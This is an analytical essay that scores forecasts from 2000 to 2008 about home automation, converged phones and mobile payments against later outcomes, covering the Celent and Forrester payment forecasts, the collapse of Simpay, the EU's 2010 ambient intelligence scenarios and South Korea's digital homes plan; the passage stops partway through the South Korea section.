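# How forecasts of 2000 to 2008 about smart homes, converged phones and mobile payments turned out

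## What was forecast, who forecast it, and how a forecast is scored

Between 2000 and 2008, research firms, governments, manufacturers and commentators forecast how home automation, converged devices and mobile payments would spread. Home automation is the remote or automatic control of a house's lighting, heating, locks and appliances. A converged device does the work of several devices, and the leading candidate was the mobile phone. A mobile payment is made with a phone, either at a shop's till or over a network. Many of the forecasts gave a date and a number, so they can be compared with what happened. In general, converged phones spread faster than forecast, while home automation and mobile payments spread more slowly.

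### A household in 2000

The United States kept good records of what people owned at the time. *Falling Through the Net* (2000), a report from NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, found that 51% of American households had a computer and 41.5% had internet access in August 2000. Most of the households with internet access dialled in over the telephone line, and only 4% of all households had a high-speed connection.

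In 2000, 53% of Americans had a mobile phone and 5% had a Palm Pilot, a pocket electronic organiser for addresses and appointments, according to survey figures in the National Science Foundation's *Americans' acquisition of high-technology products* (2006). People used their phones for calls and short text messages. They took photographs with a separate camera, almost always on film. In a survey of 5,100 households reported by the trade magazine TWICE, 4.4% had bought a digital camera by 1999. People listened to music outside the house on a portable player with headphones.

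Sales of these separate gadgets were rising. The industry's trade association estimated that Americans bought 6.1 million organisers in 2000, nearly 50% more than the year before, and expected sales of 9.6 million in 2001, according to HispanicAd's *PDA Owners Happy with Product … Desire More Wireless Functionality* (2001). Retail data for Christmas 2000 in ClickZ's *Tech Toys, Gadgets Competing for Consumers' Time and Money* showed gains for laptops, organisers, phones and headset stereos. A forecaster who extended these trends would have predicted that people would carry more devices.

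People paid with cash, cards and cheques. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted 42.6 billion cheques in 2000, compared with 15.6 billion credit card payments and 8.3 billion debit card payments. The Federal Reserve (2017) later calculated that the average household wrote 19.3 cheques a month.

A few homes were already automated. Jim Carroll, a Canadian writer and speaker on future trends, described one in a 1999 magazine column that he later reprinted. Its owners, a Chicago couple, had spent $100,000 on a system with a "Romance" button that drew the curtains, dimmed the lights and started the music. Carroll's *Smart Homes Will be Smarter Than You Think* reported that a worthwhile system had until then cost at least $2,000, and that worldwide spending on such equipment was between $2 billion and $4 billion a year.

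Forecasters expected three changes. Household devices would connect to one another, and owners would control them from one panel or remotely. Phones would replace cameras, music players and organisers, and take over some of the computer's work. People would pay by phone and leave their wallets at home.

Forecasts like these were not new in the 2000s. Carroll's column traced promises about the home of the future back to the 1930s, and included a 1967 television programme about the home of 2001. In payments, the precedent was the smart card, a plastic card with a chip, which the industry had promoted in the 1990s without much success. *Are mobile payments the smart cards of the aughts?* (Jacob, 2007) asked whether payment by phone would do as poorly. *Get Out Your Phone, Not Your Wallet* (Kountz, 2007), a presentation by a research firm's payments analyst, has a slide headed "Phones as wallets…have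 we been here before?"

### The forecasters and who paid them

Most of the surviving numbers come from research firms, which sell market data and forecasts to companies that make or buy technology. IDC began in the 1960s by counting how much equipment each manufacturer sold. Gideon Gartner, who had worked at IBM, founded Gartner in 1979 to advise buyers. By about 2003 there were more than 200 such firms, according to Information Age's *The Tech Sector Analysts*. Their combined revenue is uncertain. Pollock and Williams's *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* describes a $6 billion industry, while Koch's *Why corporations pay technology analysts $15 billion a year* gives the much higher figure in its title. A typical forecast gave unit sales or revenue in one market a few years ahead. The firms provided the full report to subscribers and only the headline number to journalists.

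Joel Steckel, who chaired the marketing department at New York University's business school, argued in 2000 that most of these firms gained from optimism. In NYU Stern's *Forecasting Online Shopping*, he reasoned that a forecast of enormous growth attracts attention and draws new companies into the market, where they become potential clients. Journalists and vendors then spread the figure. InternetNews' *Hot Air Rises* describes how readily both quoted Jupiter, a firm with more than 600 clients. Steckel also objected that the firms hid their methods, so outsiders could not tell a careful estimate from a guess, and that they were slow to correct themselves. Gartner told a newspaper in May 2000 that it was cutting its online shopping forecast by about 35%, but the old figure was still on its website in mid-September.

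Analyst firms also have some reason to be accurate. Gartner says its clients use its forecasts to check their own and to test business plans, and a consistently bad forecast is little use for that. A Forrester analyst told Tech Monitor that her company reviews the accuracy of its predictions every year. One consultant who had written a book on the analyst trade told Information Age that mainstream analysts were honest. They may well be, but the forecasts that reach the public could still be biased, because a firm also chooses which markets to cover and which findings to put in a press release.

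Manufacturers forecast demand for things they intended to sell. Around 2000 Nokia, then a leading phone maker, expected most internet access to take place through handheld devices within five years, as Steckel noted. A manufacturer knows its own product plans better than any outsider, but it also has to use its public forecasts to persuade investors, partners and shops. Frank Geels and Wim Smit, two scholars of innovation, argue that technology forecasts are generally optimistic because people set the first promises high to attract sponsors and get on the agenda. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, quote them with approval and extend the study of such promises to the research firms.

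Governments published national plans, usually to steer industry or justify public spending. They also collected much of the data now used to check whether forecasts came true, including NTIA's household figures. Expert panels often worked for governments. Usually, the specialists on a panel fill in a questionnaire about when a technology will arrive, see a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own. The panel's forecast is a typical date or a range of dates, and the panellists seldom stand to gain or lose by it.

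Academics had less commercial interest in their forecasts and more reason to explain their methods. Steckel built his own forecast of online shopping from a diffusion model, a standard tool in marketing research. The model assumes that a small group adopts an innovation after hearing about it in the media, and that adoption then spreads by word of mouth until everyone who will ever adopt it has done so. Because nobody could shop online without internet access, and few had access without a computer, he modelled the adoption of computers, internet access and online shopping together. He predicted that by 2004 at least 60% of US residents with access to a computer would have bought something online, and he posted his assumptions so that anyone could challenge them.

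Pundits earned their living from columns, books and speaking fees. Carroll wrote in 1999 that within three years people might be buying curtains with a microchip in them. When he reprinted the column on the website that advertises his talks, he said he had been "pretty right about the trends". Perhaps he was, but his forecast about curtains also had a three-year deadline.

### Forecasts, targets and scenarios

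Forecasts are different from goals and targets. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's *Forecasting, planning and goals* (OTexts) defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, and goals as what someone would like to happen. A target, as the term is used here, is a level that a government or company says it will bring about. If a ministry promises broadband in every home by a certain year and misses, the fault may lie in its budget as much as in its foresight, so scoring the promise as a prediction would be unfair.

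Forecasts can affect what they predict, because people act on them. Pollock and Williams discuss the best-known case, Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. Chip makers believed it and paid for the research that kept it true.

A scenario is a story of a possible future, usually without a probability. The method owes much to the American strategist Herman Kahn, whose career Muehlhauser (2017) outlines. In the mid-2000s, an article in *The Economist* offered three scenarios for the "digital home" (summarised in IFTF's *The Economist on the digital home*): one company or alliance wins, the rivals agree on open standards, or the rivals keep fighting and consumers still don't care. Scenarios like these can help a company prepare, but they cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, because together they allow almost any outcome.

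### Error factor and lag

Two measures are enough to score a numerical forecast. The error factor is the forecast quantity divided by the quantity observed in the year the forecast was for, so a value above 1 means the forecast was too high. The lag is the number of years between the date forecast for a level of adoption and the date the market reached it.

In an invented example, a firm forecasts that 40 million units of a device will be sold in 2006. Actual sales that year are 10 million, so the error factor is 40 / 10 = 4. Sales then grow by 32% a year, to 13.2 million in 2007, 17.4 million in 2008, 23.0 million in 2009, 30.4 million in 2010 and 40.1 million in 2011. They first reach the forecast level in 2011, so the lag is 5 years.

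Growth connects the two measures. If sales start at the observed level and grow at a constant yearly rate, they reach the forecast level once they have multiplied by the error factor. In symbols, (1 + growth rate)^lag = error factor. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

lag = ln(error factor) / ln(1 + growth rate)

and in the example ln(4) / ln(1.32) = 1.386 / 0.278, or 5.0 years. The same error factor can mean very different delays:

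| Error factor | Lag at 10% growth | Lag at 32% growth | Lag at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 4 | 14.5 years | 5.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 24.2 years | 8.3 years | 3.3 years |

If a forecast is four times too high but the market doubles every year, the market reaches the forecast level two years late, and a company that built a factory on the forecast might survive the delay. If the market grows 10% a year, the delay is more than 14 years, and the company would not survive it. An error factor below 1 gives a negative lag, which means the market reached the forecast level before the forecast date.

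The formula is an approximation because growth is rarely constant. NTIA says adoption usually follows an S-curve, with fast percentage growth from a tiny base, slower percentage growth as the numbers become large, and then a levelling off. The formula should therefore use the average growth rate over the whole gap, because the rapid growth of a product's first years would make the lag look too short. If the market has still not reached the forecast level, only a minimum lag can be reported.

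What the forecast counted also matters. Units sold in a year are different from the installed base, which is all the units in use at a given time. Revenue forecasts are harder still to interpret, because falling prices can leave revenue short even if every expected buyer makes a purchase. Steckel chose to forecast the number of online shoppers partly because a revenue forecast would have required him to be right about their spending as well.

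### Deciding whether a forecast came true

Resolution criteria are the definition and data used to decide whether a forecast came true. Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitely whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while "Will the US lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050?" does much better.

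Few forecasters of the 2000s wrote criteria of this kind, and the choice of criteria can affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does. Steckel reports that, after 1999 had ended, the Boston Consulting Group estimated that year's US online consumer revenue at $36 billion and the Direct Marketing Association estimated it at $3.9 billion. A forecast that matched one estimate exactly would have an error factor of about 9 against the other. Smaller gaps appear even in good data, for example when one survey counts households and another counts people. NTIA found a computer in 51% of households in 2000, while the survey behind the National Science Foundation's table found that 59% of people had one at home.

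The term "mobile payment" has the same difficulty. Jacob's definition covers in-person and remote payments made by phone or another mobile device. Someone who counts only payments made by holding a phone to a till will find far fewer.

If nobody fixes the criteria beforehand, the forecaster can adjust them afterwards. Pollock and Williams watched this happen at an industry conference, where a Gartner analyst invited more than 200 people to judge his old predictions. He had said in 1996 that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people raised their hands to agree that this had come true. He then asked how many campuses had "hybrid or blended" courses, and moved on after a few more people raised their hands. The fairest procedure is to hold forecasters to their own definitions. If they gave none, a forecast can still clearly succeed or fail if every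 reasonable reading gives the same answer.

### Why calibration is mostly out of reach

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance occur. Measuring it requires stated probabilities, which forecasters of this period rarely gave. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, describes the same problem in forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time is poorly calibrated if he claimed 90% confidence and well calibrated if he claimed 50%.

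Gartner's *Desktop PC Market Predictions, 2003* is an exception, and it shows that scoring a forecast takes much more than a stated probability. It opens with six planning assumptions, one at 0.6 probability, three at 0.7 and two at 0.8. If these were perfectly calibrated, one would expect about 4.3 of the six to come true, but six is too few to distinguish good calibration from luck. Some are also hard to judge. The assumption that flat panels would exceed half of all monitors shipped by 2005 is clear enough, but the one that bears on the automated home is that "sufficient" standards would emerge by 2007 to "accelerate" home networking, which is vague. The assumption at 0.6 is growth of 7 percent a year, with no range given, so it is unclear whether 6 percent would have counted.

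Muehlhauser raises the further problem that forecasts differ in difficulty. Predicting that more people will own phones next year, for example, takes no skill. The remedy is to compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, but the figures needed for this comparison are often missing.

### What survives of the record

Much of what these forecasters wrote is now hard to find, and what survives is not a fair sample. Research firms sold their full reports and gave away their press releases, so mostly the press releases remain. These give the headline number but often omit the definition, the assumptions and any more cautious case. They also lean towards good news, and Steckel complained that firms competed for publicity by broadcasting their most optimistic findings. Accurate forecasts of modest growth may have reached only subscribers.

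Later writers then choose which forecasts to quote. Information Age printed a box of "dodgy forecasts" that compared three predictions for online trade between businesses, from $4.4 trillion to $7.29 trillion by 2004 or 2005, with a US economy of $10.1 trillion in 2001. It printed no box of forecasts that had turned out about right. Muehlhauser found that, in the wider argument, believers in long-range forecasting list the hits and sceptics list the failures. This selection does not affect the error factor of a single forecast, but an average over the forecasts that people kept and quoted will probably make the forecasters of the 2000s look more excitable than they were.

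## 2000 to 2003: the first forecasts of payment by mobile phone

Around 2000, phone companies, banks and start-ups launched services that let people pay with a mobile phone, and research firms began to forecast how much people would spend this way. PaySys Consultancy, in *Wallets are all the rage* (2017), dated these first services to the dotcom boom and wrote that the crash of 2000 ended many of the projects. Most of the surviving forecasts date from 2001 and 2002, after the crash.

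### How people paid by phone

The most common method of paying by mobile phone was the premium-rate text message. To buy a ring tone, a customer texted a special number and received the ring tone on the phone. The mobile network operator added the price to the customer's phone bill or deducted it from their prepaid credit, then kept a share and passed the rest to the seller. Hartmann, of the European Central Bank, wrote in *E-Payments Evolution* that this was the dominant way to pay for ring tones, logos and games, and that all more advanced kinds of mobile payment were less developed.

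Operators were well equipped to collect small sums because, as Priso (2006) pointed out in *Mobile Payments*, a master's thesis at MIT, they already billed calls by the second, for amounts as small as one cent. But they had no experience of lending customers larger amounts, and few prepaid customers would want to leave a large balance with a phone company. In *Mobile Payment Market and Research*, a 2006 review of 97 academic papers, Dahlberg, Mallat and colleagues listed sellers' complaints about high fees, quarrels over how to share the revenue, and the difficulty of charging customers of other networks.

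For larger purchases, the phone needed access to a bank account or card. Priso described several ways to provide this. In Spain, Visa Movil linked a customer's phone number to a Visa card. The customer gave the number to the merchant, who typed it into a terminal. The system then called the customer, who approved the payment with a PIN. In France, Orange tested a phone with a built-in card reader between 2000 and 2003. Customers still had to carry a bank card, which they passed through the reader before entering a PIN. The bank then confirmed the payment by text message. The banks kept all the transaction fees, while Orange earned only the price of the texts.

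### The forecasts

The boldest forecast appeared in Celent's *Wireless Payments* on 8 January 2001. Celent, a research firm that advises banks, expected more than 60 million people worldwide to use mobile payments by 2004 and to spend over $50 billion, or about $830 each. It also expected wireless payments to make up 24% of all internet transactions by the end of 2002. In its announcement, Celent did not define a wireless payment or say whether the 24% referred to the number of transactions or their value.

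In October 2001 the Yankee Group, a research firm in Boston, published a forecast for the United States, where almost nobody yet paid by phone. *Wireless Transactions to Top $15 Billion in 2006* (Bonisteel, 2001) reported that Yankee expected 50 million Americans, about 26% of wireless users, to spend a total of $15 billion by phone on digital content and physical goods in 2006. That would be 2–3% of all non-cash electronic transactions, according to Finextra's *Yankee Group warns of mobile payments threat to banks*.

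The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan followed in March 2002 with a forecast of 25 billion for 2006, but reports differed on the currency. Gregson (2002), in *Frost & Sullivan says mobile commerce poised for growth*, gave the figure in dollars, as did *Insight Analysis* from The Media Leader, a British trade site. Finextra, which covers financial technology, gave it in pounds. Dollars are much more likely, because a British outlet would have had little reason to convert pounds to dollars. The forecast probably covered Europe, because the firm's catalogue lists *Mobile Commerce Payments* (2002), apparently the full report, under that region. At the exchange rate of the time, $25 billion was about €28 billion.

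Frost & Sullivan expected mobile payments to equal about 15% of online consumer spending. Purchases on the mobile internet would make up 39% of the mobile total, and payments between individuals 34%. Vending machines, parking meters, shops, taxis and ordinary websites would account for the rest.

By 2003 at least one forecaster, the ARC Group, was more modest. It expected mobile payments to reach $20 billion worldwide by 2005, growing more than 100% a year, according to Finextra's *M-payments set to increase to $20 billion by 2005*. At that rate the market would more than quadruple in two years, so ARC must have put the 2003 market below $5 billion.

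There was some evidence of demand. The Media Leader reported in 2002 that the consultancy A.T. Kearney had surveyed 5,600 mobile phone users on four continents and found that 44% would like to use their phones for small purchases, though only 2% had ever done so. Kearney's analyst was wary of the 44% figure, saying that eighteen months earlier people had been just as keen to use the internet on their phones, and their interest had since fallen drastically.

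### Forrester's dissent

Forrester, another research firm, thought the enthusiasm was misplaced. It announced its report, "Mobile Payment's Slow Start", in a press release headed "Can't Pay, Won't Pay". The release, *European Mobile Payments*, is undated, but Forrester uses "last year" in it to mean 2000, so it must be from 2001.

Forrester had interviewed 50 European retailers: 20 that sold online, 20 with physical shops and 10 that sold services. The online and physical retailers believed that mobile payment would account for 10% of their transaction value within three years, which means by about 2004. Michelle de Lussanet, the Forrester analyst, replied that this was "at least a decade away". She named three barriers that would last for the next five years:

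- Consumers were not ready to change how they paid, and they did not trust mobile payment.
- Providers would go on resisting collaboration on full-featured services.
- Technology that was easy to use, cheap, secure and standardised would take years to roll out.

Forrester then built a model from consumer spending data and forecast mobile payments of €26 billion in Europe in 2005, or €87 per mobile phone user and 0.5% of consumer spending excluding housing and vehicles. Content such as ring tones had brought in €51 million in 2000, about half the market, and would bring in €5 billion in 2005. Small payments in the physical world, for example at vending machines, would take the lead in 2003, and larger ones, such as supermarket shopping, in 2005. Forrester expected the Nordic countries and Germany to adopt fastest, at €10.90 per user per month, and a group including France and Spain to adopt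 slowest, at €3.47. It dismissed small payments for content on the PC, such as single news articles, as "a waste of time".

Forrester's forecast was low compared with the retailers' 10%, but no lower than those of the enthusiasts. Frost & Sullivan's €28 billion was for 2006, a year later, and about a third of it was payments between individuals, which Forrester's five segments did not include. Excluding those payments, Frost & Sullivan expected about €19 billion in 2006, while Forrester expected €26 billion in 2005. Yankee's $15 billion comes to $78 for each of the roughly 190 million wireless users it expected in the United States, and Forrester's €87 was also about $78 at the 2001 exchange rate. For Forrester to be right, the market would have had to triple every year for five years, from about €100 million in 2000.

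### What the market came to

Nobody seems to have measured the market of 2003 to 2006 properly. Hartmann explained why "reliable and comprehensive figures" were hard to find. Payment statistics generally left out premium-rate messages because those were part of the operator's business with its own customer. A phone payment drawn on a card might appear as a card payment, and statisticians usually counted one drawn on a bank account as a direct debit. Central banks tried to learn more, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves them, collected information from 95 countries and territories for its *Survey of developments in electronic money and internet and mobile payments* (2004). The survey defined a mobile payment by the channel through which the payment instruction entered the payment system, but a bank that processes a card payment may have no record of that channel.

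The closest usable estimate is for 2008. Arthur D. Little's *Global M-Payment Report Update* (2009) put mobile payments worldwide at $28.9 billion that year, with Western Europe's share at 13%. That share comes to about $3.8 billion, or €2.6 billion at the year's average exchange rate. The consultancy based its estimates on interviews with more than 70 experts and on industry reports, so they are much less reliable than a count. Its broad definition included ring tones, prepaid phone credit, parking, shopping, utility bills and money sent between individuals, but excluded mobile banking services such as balance reports and larger transfers.

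Other firms' figures were higher. Informa, a research firm, forecast mobile transactions of $860 billion in 2013 and called this a twelve-fold increase in five years, according to TMCnet (2009). That implies about $72 billion in 2008, two and a half times Arthur D. Little's estimate, but Informa included mobile banking. Celent's *Mobile Commerce* (February 2006) forecast $24 billion worldwide for 2006 and $55 billion for 2008, with nearly $3 billion for the United States in the coming year.

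Estimates for 2008 can still test forecasts for earlier years. If the market grew in between, as it almost certainly did, dividing a forecast by the 2008 estimate gives the minimum factor by which the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | Region and year | Amount forecast | Nearest estimate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celent, January 2001 | World, 2004 | $50 billion | $28.9 billion in 2008 | at least 1.7 |
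| Forrester, 2001 | Europe, 2005 | €26 billion | €2.6 billion in 2008 | at least 10 |
| Yankee Group, October 2001 | United States, 2006 | $15 billion | nearly $3 billion in 2006 | about 5 |
| Frost & Sullivan, March 2002 | Europe, 2006 | €28 billion | €2.6 billion in 2008 | at least 11 |
| ARC Group, 2003 | World, 2005 | $20 billion | $28.9 billion in 2008 | unknown |

Celent's minimum of 1.7 understates its error, because the market had four extra years to grow. Utility bills also made up about 35% of the 2008 total, and Arthur D. Little found that people without bank accounts were paying them by phone far more than expected. ARC's forecast gives a better idea of the true error. ARC expected the market to more than double each year and reach $20 billion in 2005. On that forecast, the market would have been below $10 billion in 2004, making Celent's $50 billion more than five times too high.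 Celent later forecast that the market would reach $50 billion about four years late, but by Arthur D. Little's count it had still not done so in 2008, so the delay was more than four years.

Celent's forecast of 24% of internet transactions cannot be scored as exactly, but it was almost certainly wrong. Only 2% of the phone users Kearney surveyed had ever paid by phone, and the survey came out just months before Celent's deadline.

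The figure used to test Yankee's forecast was itself a forecast, made after the year it covered had begun. Other evidence also suggests the American market was small. In a paper written after June 2006, the Boston Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, still described mobile payments as "on the horizon".

The currency of Frost & Sullivan's forecast matters little. If it was in pounds after all, the error factor was at least 16. In 2009 the firm announced that mobile money in Western Europe was "finally set to take off" and would be worth up to €5 billion by 2013, according to Finextra's *Mobile money set to take off in Europe*. That was less than a fifth of what the firm had expected by 2006.

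ARC came closest, with a lag of at most three years. It had the advantage of forecasting only two years ahead, after many early services had disappointed. Taga and Karlsson wrote in *Making M-Payment Work* that the first revenue figures "ended the hype".

### Was the sceptic right?

De Lussanet was right about the retailers, who had expected mobile payments to reach 10% by about 2004. Forrester's *EU-7 Mobile Payments Will Nearly Triple To €148 Billion By 2021* reports that mobile payments made up only 3% of retail payments in seven EU countries in 2016, so her estimate of "at least a decade" was, if anything, cautious.

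Her firm had forecast €26 billion for 2005. The same later Forrester research put mobile payments at €52 billion in 2016. If the market grew evenly from €2.6 billion in 2008, it grew about 46% a year and passed €26 billion around 2014, nine years late. The two estimates use different definitions and cover different countries, so the lag could easily be a few years longer or shorter.

The forecast probably went wrong because Forrester took a small share of a very large total, half of one percent of the more than €5 trillion a year that European consumers spent on the goods and services it counted. Content accounted for only €5 billion of the forecast. Almost all of the remaining €21 billion was to come from vending machines, shops and other physical locations, where de Lussanet's barriers were highest. She expected those barriers to last until about 2006, yet Forrester's model included grocery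 payments by phone in 2005. The Fonecast's *European mobile wallet payments expected to grow 275% in five years* reports a Berg Insight estimate that shoppers in Europe spent less than €100 million through mobile wallets in stores in 2012. That estimate leaves out parking and vending machine payments by text message, but it includes supermarket payments. If Forrester had fully applied its own barriers, it might have forecast little beyond the €5 billion for content, and its minimum error factor would have been about 2.

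Some of these barriers were better founded than others. Dahlberg and colleagues found that most, if not all, of the dozens of mobile payment services in a 2002 list for the EU had closed by 2006. Meanwhile, Visa Electron, a payment card, and PayPal, which let people pay online through an account tied to their email address, spread rapidly. Consumers were evidently willing to change how they paid when the new method was good enough, which counts against de Lussanet's claim that they were not ready. Dahlberg and colleagues suggested that phone technology may have been too immature and awkward to attract consumers, merchants or banks, as she had expected. Her point about collaboration was soon tested on a large scale.

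### Simpay

In February 2003 four of Europe's largest operators, Orange, Telefónica Móviles, T-Mobile and Vodafone, founded a joint venture that they later named Simpay. A seller who wanted to charge purchases to phone bills had to deal with each operator's system separately. Simpay was to provide one system that worked across operators and borders. A customer would click a "buy with Simpay" button, and the price would go on the phone bill or come out of prepaid credit. Finextra's *European m-payments scheme SimPay collapses* reported that the operators meant it for purchases of less than €10.

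Simpay originally planned to operate in 20 countries by 2004, but it finished the technical specifications for its first product only in April of that year. In early 2005 it planned to launch in Spain by the middle of the year, then in Britain and Belgium. Finextra's *Simpay mobile payments service to launch by mid-year* reported that those three launches were expected to reach 70 million customers and bring the industry more than €1 billion of extra revenue by 2007. In April 2005 Simpay postponed the launch and limited it to Spain. T-Mobile withdrew in June, and on 24 June Simpay announced that it was abandoning the European service. It therefore added no revenue in 2007, so no error factor can be calculated.

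In its closing statement, Simpay said only that one founder had decided not to launch. Outsiders mostly pointed to cost. Operators already made money from premium-rate messages, and analysts quoted in RCR Wireless' *M-commerce effort Simpay collapses* thought a shared system would be far more expensive. Joseph Levine of the Yankee Group said that putting a purchase on a phone bill was already costly, and that Simpay added another party to pay. In a blog post, *Simpay ends immediately* (2005), a payments specialist suspected that the operators had discovered what it would cost to account for every transaction properly, and preferred their own "quick-and-dirty" arrangements, which earned more and attracted less attention from regulators.

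Key Pousttchi, who led a research group on mobile commerce at the University of Augsburg, thought the operators had also chosen the wrong problem. In an interview published by the German science news service idw, he said that people bought hardly anything through their phones except ring tones and logos, so few needed a payment system that worked across Europe. He said about half of Germans would be willing to pay by phone in some situation, but operators needed the banks for the payments these people wanted to make. Pousttchi had an interest in this conclusion, because his group had just published a design for national systems run jointly by operators and banks.

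His remedy also had a difficulty. Dave Birch, a payments consultant, argued in 2007 that banks would not share their card fees with operators because the margins were too thin. Using figures from the accounting firm Deloitte, he estimated that a typical British credit card payment might leave the operator a penny to cover its costs and the phone subsidy.

De Lussanet called Simpay "doomed from the start". Its failure supports her 2001 point about collaboration as a barrier, though perhaps not quite as she had put it. The operators did collaborate for two years, but gave up when the shared system looked less profitable than the separate ones they already had. Arthur D. Little found in 2009 that no successor had emerged and that the operators had gone back to national systems, which mostly ran on text messages.

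## 2001 to 2004: scenarios and national plans for the home of 2010

The automated home needed agreement among many more firms than Simpay's handful of phone companies, because the makers of its appliances, computers, phones and wiring all had to use compatible technology. Between 2001 and 2004 a European advisory group described what life with such technology might be like in 2010, the South Korean government promised 10 million digital homes by 2007, and manufacturers formed an alliance to make their products work together.

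### Europe's scenarios for 2010

In May 2000, ISTAG, a group that advised the European Commission on information technology research, commissioned four scenarios from the Commission's research institute in Seville. Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues wrote them with the help of 35 experts and published them as *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (2001). They used "ambient intelligence" to mean computing built into everyday objects, which would recognise people and respond to them, often without their noticing.

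They wrote that the scenarios "are not predictions", but they also proposed dates, around 2010, for products to reach the market. They hoped to influence the European Union's next research programme, which was to give €3.6 billion to information technology, according to CORDIS's *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*. By April 2002 a British advisory service was speaking of companies helping to make the report's "predictions become a reality", according to Times Higher Education (2002). The scenarios are therefore worth checking against what happened, although the result is not a fair measure of forecasting skill.

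The scenario they thought achievable soonest follows Maria, a businesswoman who flies to a country in the Far East to give a sales presentation. The table below splits her day into separate claims and rates each by availability, because the proposed dates were for products to reach the market, not for numbers of users. "Yes" means a well-off traveller could expect to find the thing in many countries, "partly" means only part of the claim had come true, and "no" means the thing was absent or very rare.

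| Claim about Maria | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One device on her wrist replaces her laptop, phone and organiser | Partly: phones had absorbed the organiser | Partly: many travellers still take a laptop |
| She passes through immigration without stopping | No | Partly: automatic gates read her passport, but she has to stop |
| Her hire car opens as she approaches and starts without a key | Partly: she needed an electronic fob | Yes |
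| The car guides her through the traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Software agents negotiate the price of her entry to the city centre | No | No |
| Her daughter's call comes through the car's speakers | Yes | Yes |
| Her hotel room adjusts to her preferences as she enters | No | No |
| She sets the lights and runs a bath by voice | No | Partly: the lights, but seldom the bath |
| She makes a video call on a large screen in her room | Partly: usually on a laptop | Yes |
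| Software adapts her presentation to local language and taste | Partly: rough translation only | Yes |
| She opens the presentation abroad from a secure server at home | Yes | Yes |
| She blocks all messages except urgent ones | Partly | Yes |
| Her heart monitor tells her to rest | No | Yes |

Three of the 13 claims were true in 2010 and eight are true in 2026. Phones and watches account for much of the improvement. The claim about travelling light was also more modest than it looks, because in the full story coverage is patchy and most of the time Maria still has to carry several devices in case the local systems fail.

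None of the four scenarios takes place entirely at home. The closest is about Carmen, who plans her journey to work and her shopping over breakfast. Ducatel and colleagues placed her further in the future than Maria, mainly because her city would need expensive new infrastructure. These are the claims that concern her home and her shopping:

| Claim about Carmen | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A spoken request finds her a lift with a driver going her way | Partly: websites matched drivers and passengers | Partly: apps do so, but seldom by voice |
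| Her fridge shows a recipe and highlights the missing ingredients | No | Partly: some fridges recognise some foods |
| She orders the ingredients on the fridge's screen | Partly: internet fridges were on sale, at a high price | Yes |
| Her order waits in an automatic box after the shop has closed | Partly: parcel lockers, in a few countries | Yes |
| She pays by taking the goods out of the box | No | No |
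| A radio tag on every item lets her follow it | No | No |
| The house greets her and suggests working from home because of a demonstration | No | Partly: phones warn of disruption |

None of these seven claims was fully true in 2010, and two are true now. The prediction that Maria's world would arrive before Carmen's was therefore right. A stricter test, based on actual use, would lower Carmen's score further, because few people who can order food from a fridge do so.

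Terence Eden's *How close are we to a vision for 2010?* (2026) compares the same scenarios with the present. His verdicts mostly agree with the tables, but he judges some claims by whether the technology exists and others by whether people like it. He rejects the internet fridge, for example, because users have "spurned" it. His comparison of the delivery box to an Amazon locker is too generous, since Amazon's customers normally pay before they collect. He is also too harsh in considering shared lifts finished because professional drivers have taken over, as the French company BlaBlaCar still matches private drivers with passengers.

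Eden concludes that most of the vision would be possible today with enough open standards. This is plausible for devices that have to exchange information, such as Carmen's fridge and the shop's stock system. It is less convincing for the hotel room because, as he says, Maria's music is already on her phone, so she has little reason to send her preferences to a hotel.

The technical chapters of the 2001 report contain statements much closer to forecasts, and several were good. The experts thought that devices would need common standards by about 2003 or 2004 for the vision to succeed. Neither the standards nor the vision arrived in time. The chapter on another scenario says that reliable speech recognition in everyday surroundings was not expected by 2010, because of background noise and differences between voices. Amazon launched its first voice-controlled speaker in late 2014. The report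 also warns that the pace of change would depend on how quickly people replaced devices and buildings. It predicts "oases" of intelligence in hotels, airports and offices, with "deserts" between them. To make faster change believable, it has to imagine an economy in which people leased their household appliances and so replaced them more often.

Aarts, Bourlard and colleagues (2003), in *ISTAG in FP6*, returned to ambient intelligence for the same advisory group and chose not to define it more tightly. This may have suited a research programme, which benefits from a broad theme, but it left no criteria for judging whether the vision as a whole had been achieved. The South Korean government, by contrast, gave a number and a year.

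### South Korea's 10 million digital homes

In May 2003 South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication announced in *Building Digital Homes in 10 Million Households* that 61% of the country's households would have a digital home by 2007. The government and private companies would together spend 2 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion. IT World Canada reported that the ministry did not say how much each would pay. Ten million households is 61% of about 16.4 million, so the ministry must have expected the total to grow from the 14.3 million counted in the 2000 census.

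The plan was meant to help industry as well as residents. About 10 million households already had broadband, and the phone companies needed something new to sell them. Appliance makers faced a saturated market for fridges and washing machines. Builders had recently become free to set the prices of flats and wanted features that would distinguish theirs from others. The ministry forecast that digital homes would generate 22 trillion won of production between 2003 and 2007 and create about 160,000 jobs.

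It was frank about the obstacles. An internet fridge cost about 5 million won, two to three times as much as an ordinary one. Samsung and LG, the two largest appliance makers, used different standards for sending signals over a home's electrical wiring. Remote treatment by doctors was one of the promised services, but the law prohibited it. Phone companies' contracts allowed only one computer per internet address, and a company could cancel the contract of a customer who connected several devices through one address without permission. A digital home would have to do something like this.

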